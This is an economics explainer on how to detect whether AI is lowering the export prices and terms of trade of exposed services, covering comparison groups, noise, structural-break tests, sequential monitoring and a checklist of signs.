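The overall terms of trade can fall sharply for reasons unrelated to exports. In June 2026, American importers paid 45.4% more for petroleum than a year earlier, according to BLS. If another country faced the same increase and fuel made up 15% of its imports, its terms of trade would fall from 100 to about 93.6 with no change in any export price. So it makes sense to study export prices alone first, then add import prices.

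Export prices fall together in a world slump. Comparing a country's AI-exposed exports with its less exposed ones, and one exporter with its rivals, helps to identify such a slump. For India's back-office work, the less exposed export could be garments and the rival could be the Philippines.

| What happened | India's back-office price | India's garment price | The Philippines' back-office price |
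|---|---|---|---|
| World slump | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Weaker rupee | Falls | Falls | Changes little |
| AI does office work more cheaply everywhere | Falls | Changes little | Falls |
| Only Indian back-office firms become more productive | Falls | Changes little | Falls less, as rivals try to keep orders |

Comparing an exporter only with its rival would miss a decline that affects both. If AI lowers the price of office work everywhere, the terms of trade of India and the Philippines fall together and the gap between them stays at zero.

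The garment comparison can also fail, because garment prices respond to tariffs and cotton prices, and a recession may hit discretionary software projects harder than shirts. It is therefore better to compare against several less exposed exports. The price gap between the two groups should also have been steady for years before AI arrived. Analysts should choose the groups before looking at the prices, because otherwise it is easy to label whatever fell as "exposed".

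A comparison also removes noise, provided the two prices usually move together. If each has yearly shocks of 3% and the correlation between them is r, the gap has shocks of

3% · √(2 · (1 − r))

At r = 0.8 this is 1.9%. At r = 0.5 the gap is as noisy as either price alone, and at lower values of r it is noisier. *Sequential monitoring for cointegrating regressions* (Trapani and Whitehouse, 2020) develops a test that follows series that wander but keep a stable relationship, such as the rates of two rival exporters, and signals when the relationship changes or breaks down.

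### How long 3% noise hides a decline

Suppose the price of a service has yearly shocks of about 3%, and the aim is an estimate at least two standard errors from zero. The standard-error formulas for shocks that fade and shocks that last then give these waiting times in years:

| Yearly decline | Shocks fade | Shocks last |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 36 |
| 2% | 5 | 9 |
| 4% | 4 | 2 to 3 |

A steep decline therefore shows up soon even in the harder case. (It takes slightly longer if shocks fade, because a line through three or four scattered points has a very uncertain slope.) Even then, the chance of crossing the threshold is only about one in two. To reach an 80% chance, a 4% decline takes four to five years if shocks last, and a 1% decline takes about 70 years.

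The quick result also assumes that the 3% is known from earlier years and still holds. An economist who has to estimate the noise from the same few observations needs a much stricter threshold, and a 4% decline then takes about five years to detect instead of two or three. A single tariff or large contract can dominate a series of three numbers.

If shocks last, quarterly data offer almost no more evidence of a decline than yearly data. A typical yearly shock of 3% is made up of four quarterly shocks of about 1.5% that partly cancel out, and the estimate of the average decline depends only on the first and last prices. Quarterly data do help measure the size of the noise, and they give a first reading sooner after the event. If shocks fade, quarterly data add some evidence about the decline, but not much when the shocks take a year or more to fade.

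Tracking many related prices helps more. If the prices of sixteen kinds of outsourced work have independent shocks of 3%, their average has shocks of only 0.75%, and a common decline of 1% a year reaches two standard errors in two to three years instead of 36. But the shocks are rarely independent. If the correlation between any two prices is 0.2, the average has shocks of 1.5% and detection takes nine years. Adding hundreds more prices would shorten this only to about seven years, because shared shocks don't average out. Subtracting the prices of less exposed exports removes much of the shared part, so this comparison and the larger sample work best together.

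### Choosing a test

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's 1998 method finds breaks in an existing record, so it is good for dating a decline afterward. A computer tries the possible sets of break dates, fits a separate trend to each stretch between them, and keeps the dates that leave the smallest errors. It then tests whether one more break would improve the fit by more than chance would. Each stretch needs a minimum length, often 15% of the record. In a 20-year record that is three years, so the method can't place a break in the last two.

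In 2003, Donald Andrews proposed a test for breaks at the very end of a sample. It measures how far the last few observations stray from the earlier pattern and compares that with the same measure for every earlier stretch of equal length. If the latest stretch is more extreme than 95% of the others, the test rejects stability. The noise doesn't have to follow a standard distribution. But with only ten earlier stretches for comparison, the test can't show that a deviation is rarer than about one in ten.

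An unusually large fall in prices can be temporary. Prices of American imports from China fell by 3.6% in the year to November 2025, the largest yearly drop since the BLS first published the index in 2003. An end-of-sample test at that point would probably have rejected stability. But in the year to June 2026 the index rose by 1.3%, its largest yearly increase since 2022.

Repeating an ordinary test every quarter also makes a false alarm increasingly likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in five years is 64%. Real quarterly tests share most of their data, so the chance is lower, but it still grows as tests are repeated. Classical quality control in factories allows for an eventual false alarm. The method of Chia-Shang Chu, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White (1996) instead keeps the chance of ever raising one at a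 small fixed level, as *Nonparametric sequential change-point detection for multivariate time series* (2020) explains.

A simple version for a falling price starts with a quiet learning period of m quarters and takes the average price change in it as normal. Each new quarter, the economist adds the shortfall from that average to a running total. The alarm goes off when the total passes a boundary:

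running total > c · s · √m · (1 + k/m)

Here k is the number of new quarters, s is the size of a typical quarterly shock, and c depends on how many false alarms one will tolerate. The boundary rises over time because a random walk drifts further the longer it runs.

Suppose the learning period lasts ten years, monitoring lasts another ten, and a decline of 4% a year begins on the first day of monitoring. The table shows when the expected running total reaches the boundary. The alarm comes sooner at least half the time.

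| Chance of a false alarm in ten years | One price, 3% yearly noise | Average of nine separate prices, 1% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (c = 1.82) | 7.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 5% (c = 1.39) | 4.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 20% (c = 0.91) | 2.7 years | 0.8 years |

Open-ended monitoring at a 5% false-alarm rate would need c = 1.96, and the first delay in that row would grow from 4.9 to 8.7 years. A fixed end date therefore shortens the delay considerably, and *Sequential monitoring for explosive volatility regimes* (2024) uses a boundary of this kind. With a single noisy price, a decline of 1% a year would typically never reach the 5% boundary, because ten quiet years leave the normal trend uncertain by almost one percentage point, too much to tell whether the new trend differs from it. With nine separate prices, detection takes about eight years.

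Economists can also change the shape of the boundary with a tuning parameter, which Trapani and Whitehouse allow to vary between 0 and ½. A lower boundary in the first quarters catches an early change sooner, but the boundary must then be higher later. Some tests are also slow because they compare the learning period with all the data so far. Old data then delay detection, as *Inference for nonstationary time series of counts with application to change-point problems* (2020) notes. If the price is quiet for 40 quarters and then falls by 1% in each of the next eight, the average change over all 48 is only −0.17%. Comparing the learning period with only the recent quarters avoids this.

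When there are dozens of related prices, another option is to estimate the few common movements behind them and monitor those, as *Sequential testing for structural stability in approximate factor models* (2017) does. Its threshold is set to make false alarms as rare as possible, so the method suits an official announcement better than an early warning.

A government can use different rows of the table for different decisions. A 20% alarm is enough to justify asking exporters for more data. Redirecting training budgets away from call center work is expensive to undo, so it should wait for a stricter alarm or other evidence.

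An alarm alone doesn't show whether the price dropped once or is still falling. Resetting the baseline after the alarm and starting again would show which, but that means another wait. The price of AI work gives an earlier hint. A single drop is more likely once the cost of a finished task, including checking, has stabilized.

### A checklist

When the data are noisy, the absence of alarms is weak evidence against a decline. If lasting shocks typically move the terms of trade by 3% a year in either direction, an average change of zero over five years is still compatible with an underlying fall of 2.7% a year. With 1% shocks, the same result would rule out a fall steeper than about 0.9% a year. The signs against a decline listed below therefore require an observed change, such as growing volumes, and not just the absence of alarms.

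| Sign | Price | Volume | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leading** | | | |
| AI plus checking costs less per finished task than the exporter charges | Likely to fall, since buyers have an alternative | Likely to fall if buyers switch | Rises for the customer, perhaps not for the exporter |
| Orders fall while rates hold | Unchanged so far | Falling | No information |
| Matched renewals get cheaper at constant exchange rates | Falling | Unknown until the renewal rate is in | Rising if hours fall for the same work |
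| A brand repeats a large order for robot-sewn basic garments at Bangladesh's pre-duty price | Likely to fall in every market | Work may leave | Rises where the robots are |
| **Confirming** | | | |
| Exposed exports fall against less exposed ones, and rivals' exposed exports fall too | Falling because of something specific to that work | Check separately | Check separately |
| Prices and volumes of exposed exports fall together for several years | Falling | Falling, so weaker foreign demand is the likely cause | Too small a gain to win back the orders |
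| Revenue per hour falls after paying for AI | Falling faster than productivity rises | Any | Too small a gain to protect the exporter |
| A second alarm follows after a new baseline | Still falling, not a single drop | Any | No information |
| **Disconfirming** | | | |
| Prices fall, volumes grow and revenue per hour rises | Falling, but an hour of work probably buys more | Growing | Rising faster than the price falls |
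| Less exposed exports fall just as much | Falling because of a slump or the currency | Often falling for a while | No information |
| Matched prices recover when a tariff ends or demand returns | Back near the old level | Recovering | No change needed |
| Renewals level off while AI keeps getting cheaper and better | Dropped once, or held | Steady or growing | Perhaps rising, if hours per task still fall |
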